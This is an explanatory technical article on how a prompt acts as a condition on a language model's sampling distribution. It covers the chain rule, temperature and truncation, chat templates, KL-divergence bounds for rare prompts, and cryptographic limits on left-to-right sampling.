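# Prompts as conditions on a language model's sampling distribution

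## Language models as probability distributions over text

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to texts. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude do this one word at a time, by computing how probable each possible next word is given the text so far. A program can then pick a word at random according to those probabilities, add it to the text and repeat the step, so the same system can also be used to write texts. In this description, a user's prompt is the beginning of a text and the model's answer is a randomly sampled continuation. The description is mathematically exact, but it is harder to say how much it explains about the behaviour of real models, and even stating that question properly takes a little probability theory.

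The idea dates from the late 1940s. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) recount in *Speech and Language Processing* that Claude Shannon had people guess a passage of English letter by letter, correcting them when they were wrong, to measure how much information the language carries. The term "language model" came later, from Fred Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM, which began work in 1975.

### Tokens and the joint distribution

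Language models process and generate text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words, while words in other languages are split into more tokens. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. A model's vocabulary is a fixed, finite list of tokens, and a text is a finite sequence of tokens from that list. A special end marker shows where the text stops.

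Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), define a language model as a probability distribution over all finite texts. Every text gets a probability of zero or more, and the probabilities sum to one. They can still sum to one even though there are infinitely many texts. In the smallest example Cotterell and colleagues give, the vocabulary is the single letter *a*, and the empty text has probability 1/2, "a" 1/4, "aa" 1/8 and so on, which adds up to one. The distribution is called joint because it covers all the tokens of a text together, not each position separately.

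A slightly larger invented model, with a vocabulary of four words, shows why "together" matters. It always writes two tokens and stops. The first is "sun" with probability 0.8 or "rain" with probability 0.2. After "sun" comes "hat" (0.9) or "coat" (0.1); after "rain" comes "hat" (0.1) or "coat" (0.9). Multiplying along each path gives the joint distribution:

| Text | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
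| sun hat | 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.72 |
| sun coat | 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.08 |
| rain hat | 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.02 |
| rain coat | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.18 |

Adding up rows gives the probability of any single feature. "Hat" appears with probability 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 and "coat" with probability 0.26. But those two totals, even along with the 0.8 for "sun", do not determine the table. A model that picked its second word without regard to the first could have the same totals, and it would write "rain hat" far more often. (The fixed length is a convenience that people use for real models too: *conditioning prompts and fine tuning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats a text as a sequence of exactly as many tokens as fit in the model's context window, the stretch of text it can process at once.)

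### Conditional probability and the chain rule

The conditional probability of B given A, written p(B | A), is the share of A's probability that also belongs to B:

p(B | A) = p(A and B) / p(A)

In the table, "sun" has total probability 0.80, and "sun hat" accounts for 0.72 of it. Dividing 0.72 by 0.80 gives back the 0.9 that the model started from.

Multiplying both sides by p(A) turns the definition into p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B | A). Applying this repeatedly, one token at a time, produces the chain rule. For a text of n tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ,

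p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

or, more briefly, the product over all positions t of p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. For texts of varying length the end marker counts as a last token and contributes a factor of its own. Cotterell and colleagues work through the two-word text "The best": "The" has probability 0.04 at the start, "best" has 0.13 after "The", the end marker has 0.22 after "The best", and the whole text therefore has 0.04 × 0.13 × 0.22 = 0.001144.

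The chain rule is exact and assumes nothing about language. Any distribution over texts has next-token probabilities, and Cotterell and colleagues show how to derive them. The probability of a token after a given prefix (the tokens at the start of a text) is the total probability of all texts that begin with the prefix followed by that token, divided by the total probability of all texts that begin with the prefix. The rule does not determine how much computation this takes. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, point out that a distribution can have well-defined next-token probabilities that are very hard to sample from.

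Going the other way, from next-token probabilities to a distribution, has one catch. Imagine a coin that is fair on the first toss and then sticks. After heads it gives heads forever. After tails, each further step gives either another tails or the end marker, with equal chances. All the next-step probabilities are in order, yet half the total probability sits on an endless run of heads, and the finite texts sum only to one half. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) reserves the name "language model" for systems without this leak. It seems to be a curiosity more than a practical problem, since common models meet the mathematical criteria that rule it out, according to Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*

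Conditional probability also runs against the order of the text. Since p(A and B) equals both p(A) × p(B | A) and p(B) × p(A | B), setting the two equal gives Bayes' rule:

p(A | B) = p(B | A) × p(A) / p(B)

People use Bayes' rule to infer something they have not observed from something they have. Here p(A) is the probability of A before observing B, p(B | A) is the probability of observing B if A is true, and p(A | B) is the revised probability of A. In the toy model, seeing "coat" raises the probability of "rain" from 0.2 to p(rain | coat) = 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.26, or about 0.69.

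### Left-to-right sampling

Left-to-right sampling follows the chain rule one factor at a time. The sampler draws the first token from p(x₁), then the second from p(x₂ | x₁), where x₁ is the token it just drew. It continues, conditioning each draw on all the tokens so far, until it draws the end marker.

In a real model, a neural network takes the text so far at each step and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the beginning "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary reduced to four words. The scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". If the program draws "all", it appends the word to the text,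 and the network computes new probabilities for the word after "So long and thanks for all".

The probability that this procedure writes a given text is the product of the probabilities of its draws, which by the chain rule is the text's joint probability. Over a thousand runs, the toy model would write "sun hat" about 720 times and "rain hat" about 20 times. No step requires looking ahead or comparing whole texts, and softmax sums only over the vocabulary. For this reason, Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, treat ordinary generation as the computationally simple case.

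Commercial systems often alter this procedure slightly. Each odd token is improbable, but there are so many of them that plain sampling picks one fairly often and spoils the sentence. A common remedy is to divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" in the example above rises from 0.44 to 0.59 and that of "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. Near zero, the program always takes the most probable token, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as producing generic and often repetitive text. Any temperature other than 1 changes the distribution being sampled. At 0.5, the toy model would write "sun hat" about 93 per cent of the time, and near zero it would write nothing else.

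### Training by log loss

The probabilities come from training. A large model has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training the model to predict existing text. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which Meta trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. At each position, the model receives the text up to that point and assigns probabilities to the next token. The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss.

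Logarithms turn products into sums, so the losses at each position add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole text. For "sun hat" in the toy model, the losses are 0.22 and 0.11, which add up to 0.33, or −log 0.72. Training a model on single tokens therefore also trains it on the joint distribution.

What the training aims at is the source distribution, the distribution of texts from which the training data came. The gap between two distributions P and Q has a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

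KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all texts x of P(x) × log( P(x) / Q(x) )

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Suppose the toy table is the source distribution, and a model has the right probabilities for the first token but ignores that token when choosing the second, always giving "hat" probability 0.74. The KL divergence from the source to this model is about 0.25. Even a perfect model would have an average log loss of about 0.83 per text, because the source is partly random. This model's average loss is about 1.07, and the difference, apart from rounding, is the KL divergence. In general, average log loss is the unavoidable loss from the source's randomness plus the KL divergence from source to model, so lowering one lowers the other. Cotterell and colleagues show that both amount to making the training data as probable as possible.

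Two properties of this measure shape what models learn. First, because of the order of P and Q, the divergence is infinite if the model gives probability zero to a text that the source can produce, but giving a little probability to gibberish barely increases it. As Cotterell and colleagues explain, a model trained this way tends to leave some probability everywhere, which is one source of the odd tokens that lower temperatures suppress. Second, as Arnon and colleagues set out, KL divergence also obeys a chain rule. The total is the divergence at the first token plus the average divergence at each later one, weighted by how often the source produces each prefix. The lazy model is much further off after "rain" (0.92) than after "sun" (0.08), but "rain" starts only a fifth of the texts, so the average is much lower than the divergence after "rain". A low training loss is therefore good evidence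 that a model is accurate after common beginnings, but weaker evidence that it is accurate after rare ones.

The source distribution reflects what people write, which can differ from the way the world is. Wagner and Abend give the example of bananas, which language models tend to describe as green, presumably because people who write about yellow bananas seldom mention the colour. A model that reproduced its source perfectly would also tend to describe bananas as green.

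### Base models and fine-tuned models

A model trained only to predict the next token of collected text is a base model. The text is mostly web pages, filtered for quality and safety, with additions such as books and Wikipedia. Chatbot developers train the base model further to produce a fine-tuned model. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages of this training. Instruction tuning uses examples of instructions paired with good responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses, one marked as better. The last stage trains the model on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and reinforces successful attempts.

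Instruction tuning keeps the log loss and only changes the texts, so the model still estimates a distribution, now over a curated collection of helpful answers. The later stages raise the probability of outputs that score well, whether or not such outputs are common in any collection. Wagner and Abend use a coin that favours heads to show how much this can matter. A base model completing a sentence about the toss should give heads and tails in the same proportion as its training texts. If the goal is to guess the outcome correctly as often as possible, the best policy is to give heads a probability of 1, even though the coin sometimes lands tails and tails appears in some of the texts.

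A fine-tuned model still computes next-token probabilities from the text so far, so it still defines a joint distribution over text, and the chain rule and left-to-right sampling still apply. But after training on rewards, its probabilities no longer estimate how often people write a given text.

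## A prompt as a known beginning, and why it is easy to sample from

Giving the toy model the prompt "sun" fixes the first token and leaves the second to chance. More generally, a prompt is a prefix that the user supplies, and the completion consists of the tokens that the model generates after it. If the prompt has k tokens and the whole text has n, the completion is a sample from

p(xₖ₊₁, …, xₙ | x₁, …, xₖ)

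where x₁, …, xₖ are the tokens of the prompt. For "sun", crossing out the two rows of the table that begin with "rain" and rescaling the others gives "hat" 0.9 and "coat" 0.1, as before.

### The cost of sampling after a prompt

Crossing out rows in a table is impossible for a real model because the table would have too many rows. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of just ten tokens. The chain rule makes the table unnecessary.

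By definition, the conditional probability of a completion is the probability of the whole text divided by the probability of the prompt. The numerator is a product of n next-token probabilities. The denominator is the total probability of all texts that begin with the prompt, which looks like an enormous sum. But at each position after the prompt, the next-token probabilities add up to one (0.9 + 0.1 after "sun"), so summing over every possible continuation just multiplies by one. What remains of the denominator is the product of the first k next-token probabilities. (A model that leaked probability to endless texts, like the sticking coin, would be an exception.) The same k factors appear in the numerator, so they cancel:

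p(xₖ₊₁, …, xₙ | x₁, …, xₖ) = p(xₖ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₖ) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

For "sun hat", this is 0.8 × 0.9 / 0.8 = 0.9.

The network already computes every factor on the right. To sample a completion, a program puts the prompt at the start of the text and samples left to right from there. Each new token takes one evaluation of the network, as it would without a prompt.

Conditioning on other things usually involves a normalising constant, which is the total probability, before rescaling, of all texts that meet the condition. For "sun" the constant is 0.80, but the sampler doesn't have to calculate it. It also doesn't have to discard any samples. A program that generated whole texts from scratch and kept only those beginning with the prompt would discard four out of five for "rain". For a prompt of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one tenth, it would keep one text in 10²⁰. Starting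 from the prompt avoids this waste because every continuation meets the condition. Pachet and Roy therefore describe exact sampling after a fixed prefix as immediate.

Rege (2026), in *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*, pictures the possible texts as a tree. The empty text is at the root, each branch adds a token, and a complete text is a path from the root to a leaf. A prompt starts the sampler at a chosen point in the tree. To show how much this helps, Rege uses a model that slightly favours the right token at each step of one hidden path and picks tokens uniformly once it has strayed. With a vocabulary of three tokens, a path of 30 tokens and a probability of one half for each right token, Rege's formulas imply that someone who must start every text at the root needs at least 179 million samples to identify the last token with two-thirds reliability, even if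 they know the other 29. Someone who can choose the prefix can recover the entire path with the same reliability from about 5,000 single-token draws.

Sampling after an improbable prompt takes no more computation than sampling after a common one, though the model may well be less accurate. Softmax never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so even gibberish has some probability under the model, and the conditional distribution after it is well defined. (The toy model, by contrast, never begins a text with "hat", so conditioning on "hat" as the first word would mean dividing zero by zero.)

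### Jermyn's wider definition

The AI safety researcher Adam Jermyn gave a broader definition in 2022, in the LessWrong post that treats every text as exactly filling the context window. He starts from conditions in general, such as that the seventh and twelfth tokens of a text are the same. A prompt is the special case in which certain tokens are known in advance. Jermyn says prompts have two advantages over other conditions. It is easy to sample from the model given any prompt, and people have some understanding of what the model does with one. The model predicts the output of a text-generating process, given the known tokens. After "Mary had a little", for instance, it predicts how texts with that opening continue. Jermyn also lists conditions that no set of fixed tokens can express, such as that the text contains a valid chess game, and turns to fine-tuning for those.

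The first advantage does not hold for every prompt under his definition, which allows the known tokens to be anywhere in the text. One of his examples fixes the last three words as "happily ever after", and a left-to-right model has no easy way to sample from that conditional. If the toy model's last word has to be "coat", the first should be "rain" with probability 0.69, as calculated earlier with Bayes' rule. But the network gives "rain" a probability of 0.2 at the first step, and correcting this requires knowing how likely each first word is to lead to "coat". That is easy to calculate for a two-word text, but a real text has far too many possible continuations to check. Pachet and Roy also distinguish a fixed beginning, which is compatible with ordinary generation, from a fixed ending, which is a condition on a future event.

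Jermyn's claim that sampling is easy is correct if "prompt" refers only to prefixes. His second advantage does not depend on where the known tokens are, but it assumes that the model is good at predicting the process that produced the text, which is a separate matter from how easy sampling is.

### A chat as one prefix

Language models continue a sequence of tokens whether or not their developers trained them for chat, as the software company Hugging Face explains in *Chat templates*. A conversation with a chatbot is therefore also a text with a missing end, though it doesn't look like one. A chat template is software that turns the list of messages into one sequence, adding special tokens to mark who is speaking.

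In Hugging Face's example, a system message, which usually comes from the developer, describes a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate. The user then asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template places the system message before the question, with a system or user marker before each and an end-of-message marker after each, and then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the result of this kind of formatting "a single flat token sequence". The formal prompt is this entire sequence, most of which the user did not type, and the pirate's answer is the completion.

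The markers affect the conditional distribution as any other tokens do. Hugging Face warns that without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Markers also differ between models, even between two fine-tuned from the same base model, and using the wrong ones makes answers drastically worse. Some early formats used ordinary words such as "Human" and "Assistant", which also appear in other kinds of text. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), Qwen's developers avoided this ambiguity by switching to markers that never appear in pretraining text. Since a base model has no examples of these markers to learn from, their effect on the answer has to come from fine-tuning.

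When the user sends a second message, the template builds a new, longer prefix from the conversation so far, though it may leave parts out. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in its guide to the harmony format, which its gpt-oss models use, OpenAI tells developers to drop the reasoning behind earlier answers from the next prefix in most cases. Software can also add text that neither the user nor the model wrote. If the model requests a weather report, a program fetches it and inserts it as a separate message, and the model continues from there.

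A finished conversation thus mixes sampled and inserted tokens, and as a whole it is not a sample from the model's joint distribution. The model drew its first answer before the user asked the next question. Each answer is a sample conditioned on the prefix in place at the time. That prefix may leave out the start of the conversation. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, note that once a text outgrows the context window, the usual assumption is that the model conditions on only the most recent tokens.

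Hidden reasoning adds another complication. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model can always reason before it answers, and by default users receive none of the text of the reasoning. If s is the prompt, r the reasoning and a the visible answer, then

p(a | s) = sum over all r of p(r | s) × p(a | s, r)

This distribution is still easy to sample from, because the program can draw the reasoning, then draw the answer after it, and show only the answer. But the probability of a particular answer is no longer a simple product. If the toy model hid its first word, users would see "hat" 74 per cent of the time, and calculating that figure requires a sum over both possible first words. With thousands of hidden tokens, there are far too many possible sequences to add up.

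### Temperature and truncation

So far, the sampler has used the network's probabilities unchanged. With the prompt "sun" and a temperature of 0.5, the toy model writes "hat" about 98.8 per cent of the time instead of 90 per cent, so the completion is no longer a sample from the exact conditional distribution.

Truncation has a similar effect. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. After "So long and thanks for", "all" had a probability of 0.44 and "the" had 0.33. Top-k with k = 2 raises these to 0.57 and 0.43, and so does top-p with p = 0.75. The other two words, which together had a probability of 0.23, can no longer appear.

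*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) shows that some of these settings solve a precise optimisation problem. Always taking the most probable token maximises the expected score of the next token, while sampling with a temperature maximises that score plus a regularisation term that rewards spreading the probability out. The setting determines which distribution the program samples from, and the network's own distribution is one option.

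It is tempting to think that a low temperature favours texts that the model considers probable as a whole. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that this is not quite right. They compare temperature sampling with a "power distribution", which raises the probability of each whole text to a power α and rescales once at the end. Sampling at temperature 1/α raises each next-token probability to the same power but rescales at every step. As *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out, a text x then has the probability

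p(x)^α / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

where each Zₜ is the sum of the next-token probabilities at that step, each raised to the power α. The two methods agree only if the product of the Zs is the same for every text.

In the toy model it happens to be the same, because 0.9² + 0.1² is 0.82 after either first word. It differs if the model begins with "sun" (0.55) or "rain" (0.45), "hat" and "coat" are equally likely after "sun", and "coat" always comes after "rain". At a temperature of 0.5, about 60 per cent of texts then begin with "sun". Squaring the probabilities of whole texts instead makes 57 per cent begin with "rain", because "rain coat" (0.45) is more probable than either text that starts with "sun" (0.275 each). The results differ because the power distribution takes into account what comes after each token, and temperature sampling does not. However, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when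 Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that existing methods fail to sample from the power distribution accurately with a realistic amount of computation.

Truncation can also be applied to whole texts, by keeping only those made up entirely of permitted tokens and rescaling their probabilities once. This gives the model's own distribution conditioned on never leaving the permitted set, so it preserves the relative probabilities of the surviving texts. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, approximated this distribution for the Pythia family of models with an algorithm that proposes whole texts and accepts or rejects them. In most configurations, the whole-text version did worse than ordinary step-by-step truncation, which distorts those relative probabilities. At least for those models, the distortion seems to be part of why truncation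 works, so a user may have good reason to depart from the exact conditional distribution.

Some providers have removed these choices. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, requests to that model return an error if they set the temperature, top-k or top-p, or if they supply the first words of the assistant's answer. Supplying those words is called prefilling, and Hugging Face recommends it for making a model answer in a particular data format. Users of Claude Sonnet 5.5 therefore have no setting for requesting the exact conditional distribution, and the prefix has to end with a user's message.

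### Other formal readings of a prompt

Control theory offers another formal way to describe a prompt, besides conditioning. It is the study of how an input steers a system from one state to another. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies it to language models. The state is the token sequence so far, and at each step either the user adds a token or the model samples one. This describes conversations, which mix inserted and sampled tokens, more naturally than a single conditional does.

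Another question is which outputs some prompt can bring about. Bhargava and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, when placed before a passage, would make a chosen token the most probable one after it. They succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time when the target was the token that really came next, and at least 85 per cent of the time for the 75 tokens to which the model had originally given the highest probability. Sometimes four tokens or fewer were enough to make one of the least probable tokens the most probable. These results are consistent with the conditional description, since the model's tokens still come from its next-token probabilities. The search changes only the condition, and a token that is improbable under one condition can be probable under another. In the toy model, for example, "coat" is improbable after "sun" but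 probable after "rain".

A prompt can also be a program. Schuurmans and colleagues wrote a single system prompt that makes Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly apply each of 2,027 rules for rewriting symbols. Together the rules simulate a universal Turing machine, a theoretical device that can run any computer program. Each step takes the most probable token, so all the probability falls on one completion. The simulation also needs an extended form of decoding, in which the context window moves along a text longer than itself and the model appends new tokens to the end of that text. It is still correct to describe this prompt as a condition, but "program" is more informative for a task like this because the conditional description does not explain what the rules compute.

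Most users think of a prompt as an instruction. The message format in OpenAI's guide reflects this view by ranking the roles, so that if messages conflict, the system message takes priority over the developer's, which takes priority over the user's. Ignoring an instruction is a failure, but a response that ignores it can still be a good sample from the model's distribution conditioned on the prompt. Text that begins with a command does not always go on to carry it out, and on a page of exercises, one command is often followed by another.

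Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, treat a prompt as a stimulus in a behavioural experiment. They also call prompting the most natural interface for manipulating a model's conditional distribution. In one of their examples, researchers varied the prompt to test a model on a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet, and found that the model could decode messages but had trouble encoding them. Describing a prompt as a condition identifies the quantity to measure in such an experiment, but does not predict the result.

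### The formal, fidelity and inference claims

Describing prompting as conditioning may mean any of three claims, each stronger than the one before. The first, the formal claim, is that a prompt selects a conditional of the model's own distribution. This is true by definition of any system that generates text by sampling from its next-token probabilities, even an untrained network with random weights that produces gibberish. It remains true with temperature and step-by-step truncation, because the altered probabilities define their own joint distribution and the completion is a sample from a conditional of that distribution. No experiment could refute the formal claim, so it does not predict what any particular model will write.

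The fidelity claim is that the model's conditional distribution matches the source's after the same prompt. This can be false, and fidelity can vary a great deal between prompts. For example, the lazy model that ignores its first word was much closer to its source after "sun" than after "rain". Jermyn's description of a prompt, as having the model predict a text-generating process from known tokens, relies on the fidelity claim. For a chat, if role markers never occur in the pretraining text, that source has no conditional after them, so the model has to be compared with the example conversations from fine-tuning.

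The inference claim adds that the model arrives at the matching conditional by inferring a latent task, an unobserved variable such as a topic, an author or a rule that is assumed to have generated the text. Suppose the toy texts are packing lists for summer and winter trips. A model might infer from "rain" that the trip is probably in winter, and from this that "coat" is likely to come next. But a lookup table of the toy model's six next-token probabilities would produce the same completions in the same proportions without representing the season. The model and the table could differ only in their internal workings or in how they handle prompts that the table does not contain.

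## What easy sampling does not guarantee

A program can sample from a model's own conditional distribution after any prompt, using one network evaluation per token. This does not guarantee that the distribution matches the source's after the same prompt. Training may have left the model inaccurate after that prompt. It may also be that no fast program can sample from the source's conditional distribution, however long the training.

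### What a low loss implies for one prompt

Let P be the source distribution, Q the model, and e the KL divergence from source to model over whole texts. Suppose a user supplies a prompt s of k tokens. Applied to the first k tokens as a block, the chain rule for KL divergence gives

e = KL(first k tokens) + sum over all prefixes t of k tokens of P(t) × D(t)

Here P(t) is the share of source texts that begin with t, and D(t) is the divergence from the source's continuations of t to the model's. No term on the right is negative, so removing terms can only lower the total. Removing everything except the term for s leaves P(s) × D(s) ≤ e, and therefore

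D(s) ≤ e / P(s)

The lazy version of the toy model, which ignores its first word, had a whole-text divergence of about 0.25. Since "rain" begins a fifth of the texts, the divergence after "rain" could be at most about 1.2, and it was 0.92.

The bound quickly becomes useless for rarer prompts. A model with e = 0.1 is extremely accurate, with an average excess loss of 0.0001 per token over a text of 1,000 tokens. But for a prompt that begins one source text in a thousand, the bound is 0.1 / 0.001 = 100. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, shows how weak this bound is. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. Since the distance never exceeds 1 anyway, the inequality adds no information when the bound on the divergence is 2 or more.

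| Share of source texts that begin with the prompt | Limit on divergence when e = 0.1 | Limit on total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 1 in 20 | 2 | none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | none |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 10¹⁹ | none |

No proof can improve the bound, because some models reach it. Suppose s has probability 0.001 and the source always continues it with "yes", while the model gives "yes" a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ after s and matches the source everywhere else. The divergence after s is then 100, and the whole-text divergence is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. A user who typed s would almost certainly never see the right answer, even though the model's average loss would be close to the lowest possible.

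The last row of the table, which matches the earlier example of a 20-token prompt, is the realistic case. At 1,000 tokens per text, a training set of 15 trillion tokens holds 15 billion texts, so such a prompt would almost certainly not begin any of them. The model's continuation then depends on how the model generalises from other prefixes. This often works well because the same weights produce the probabilities after every prefix, but for almost every specific prompt, the training loss does not guarantee that it will.

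If the prompt is the beginning of a randomly chosen source text, the divergence D is at most e on average. With e = 0.1, at most a tenth of such prompts can have a divergence of 1 or more, and at most one in a thousand can reach 100. These bounds may not hold for the prompts people give chatbots, which are not chosen this way.

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a more elaborate guarantee, which also holds only on average. They consider tests that take a prefix and the k tokens after it and return 0 or 1, for example 1 if the tokens contain a grammatical error. A test's advantage is the difference between how often it returns 1 for the model and for the source, averaged over positions and over prefixes from source texts. If a test has advantage a, making the passages it marks with a 1 less probable lowers the model's whole-text divergence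 by at least a²n/4k, where n is the length of the texts. So if a slightly larger network cannot reduce the loss much further, no test below a certain size can have a large advantage. The required network size does not depend on the length of the text, which helps explain why training on single tokens can produce coherent paragraphs.

The proof covers recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind current chatbots, and assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss at each size. Even when both conditions hold, it guarantees little about any particular prompt. If a prompt begins one in a thousand texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the model always gets the next token wrong, a test for exactly that error has an advantage of at most one in a million.

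### A source that is hard to continue

Some gaps between model and source would remain after any amount of training. Imagine a source whose texts all have the form "N, p, q", where p and q are prime numbers, p is the smaller, and N is their product. "3233, 53, 61" is a short example, but the argument needs numbers with hundreds of digits. Arnon and colleagues credit the idea to an observation that Wu made in 2023, and Cao and Vempala prove a version with texts that begin "The prime factors of". In outline:

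1. A program can generate whole texts quickly. It draws random numbers of the right length until it has found two primes, multiplies them and writes the product first. About one in 230 numbers with 100 digits is prime, so the search is short.
2. After "N,", the source has only one possible continuation, because a whole number splits into primes in only one way. Sampling from the source's conditional therefore means writing down the factors of N.
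3. A left-to-right model that matched the source would sample from this conditional whenever someone supplied N as a prompt. Anyone with access to the model could use it to factor N.
4. No fast algorithm can factor large numbers of this kind.

Therefore, no left-to-right model that runs in polynomial time matches the source. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the text.

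The fourth premise is an unproved assumption, though a common one in cryptography. Cao and Vempala assume that, once the numbers are long enough, any given polynomial-time algorithm factors at most 1 per cent of them. They conclude that for long enough texts the total variation distance between model and source is at least 0.99. A model that was only occasionally right would not get around this. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, so a user whose model factored N once in a hundred tries could keep sampling until the product came out right. (The length matters, though. The 11-digit number in Cao and Vempala's own example, 49990139543, is no trouble for an ordinary computer.)

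The third premise relies on a left-to-right sampler's ability to start from any prefix, which is also what makes prompts convenient. The program in the first premise can't start from an N that somebody else supplies, because it chooses p and q first and then computes N from them. The order of the text also matters. If the source wrote "53, 61, 3233" instead, a model would only have to multiply.

Arnon and colleagues extend the argument from factoring to any one-way function f, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Their source outputs f(x) and then x, where x is a random string of n bits. They prove that every fast left-to-right sampler without private memory has a divergence of more than log₂ n bits from this source.

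The proof again uses the KL chain rule, which implies that if the whole-text divergence is d bits, the average divergence after f(x) is at most d. A completion passes a check if applying f to it gives the value in the prompt. The source's completions always pass, and the model's pass with some probability p. The divergence between always passing and passing with probability p is log₂(1/p). Running a check on two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them, so log₂(1/p) is at most d, and p is at least 2⁻ᵈ. A model with a divergence of 10 bits would reverse f at least once in 1,024 attempts on average. If d were log₂ n or less, the success rate would be at least 1/n, which is too high for a one-way function.

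The loss can be much larger than log₂ n. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that if one-way functions exist, there are easily sampled sources on which every fast next-token model has an excess loss at least proportional to the length of the text. According to Arnon and colleagues, the construction uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. The source outputs the string first and then the seed. If the seed has 128 bits and the string has 10,000, the unavoidable loss is 128 bits, because the seed determines the whole text. But a fast model can do little better than guess each bit of the string, so its loss is nearly 10,000 bits.

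Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) had already shown, in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, that models that compute next-token probabilities in polynomial time cannot represent a source whose next-token probabilities are hard to compute. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) notes that some of these sources have short definitions that are quick to evaluate on any given text, yet their next-token probabilities are NP-hard even to approximate. (NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.) Arnon and colleagues' result covers more models, because it includes samplers that can draw the next token without being able to compute its probability. It also holds even if the sampler's designer knows the source perfectly, so more training data would not help.

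This is compatible with Cao and Vempala's guarantee of a small network that resembles its source, because the guarantee limits the network's size much more tightly than its running time. The proven limit on running time grows exponentially with k, the number of tokens that the test examines. For k = 10 and a permitted advantage of 0.1, the limit has about 4,000 digits if the unspecified constant in the exponent is one. The actual running time may be lower, but the limit is high enough to allow slow factoring.

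Factored numbers are a tiny share of what people write, so failing on them barely raises a model's average loss. But people do not always write a text in the order others read it. A teacher may pick the solution to a puzzle first and then write a question that leads to it. It is unclear how much ordinary writing is hard to continue for this reason, and a solution that is hard for a person to find may be easy for a computer.

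### Private memory and other writing orders

The program that generates "N, p, q" keeps p and q in memory while it writes N. A basic left-to-right sampler chooses each token from the visible text alone. Arnon and colleagues study samplers that also pass k bits of private state from each token to the next. They prove that a sampler without private state can imitate such a sampler as closely as desired. The resources this requires grow roughly as 2ᵏ, and also increase with text length, vocabulary size and the required accuracy.

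The memoryless sampler imitates the original by inferring its private state from the visible text. At each position, it runs the original from many possible states, keeps the runs that produce the token in the text, and uses their states as its estimate for the next position.

Suppose the toy model draws "sun" or "rain" as the weather for a trip, without writing it down, and then writes two items for that trip, each drawn with the usual probabilities. If it uses the same weather for both items, it follows a first "coat" with a second 65 per cent of the time. If it draws the weather again for the second item, the figure is only 26 per cent. A sampler that doesn't store the weather can still reach 65 per cent by using Bayes' rule to raise the probability of "rain" to 0.69 after the first "coat".

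With one bit of state, that calculation is trivial. Remembering a 100-digit prime takes about 332 bits, which have 2³³², or about 10¹⁰⁰, possible states. Arnon and colleagues also show that estimating an unknown state distribution from independent samples takes a number of samples proportional to 2ᵏ, though this does not rule out a cleverer way to imitate the original.

A sampler can also work without memory if it can place each new token anywhere in the text. Arnon and colleagues call such a sampler insertional. For the factoring source, it writes p and q first, then inserts N in front of them. The same method works for every one-way function.

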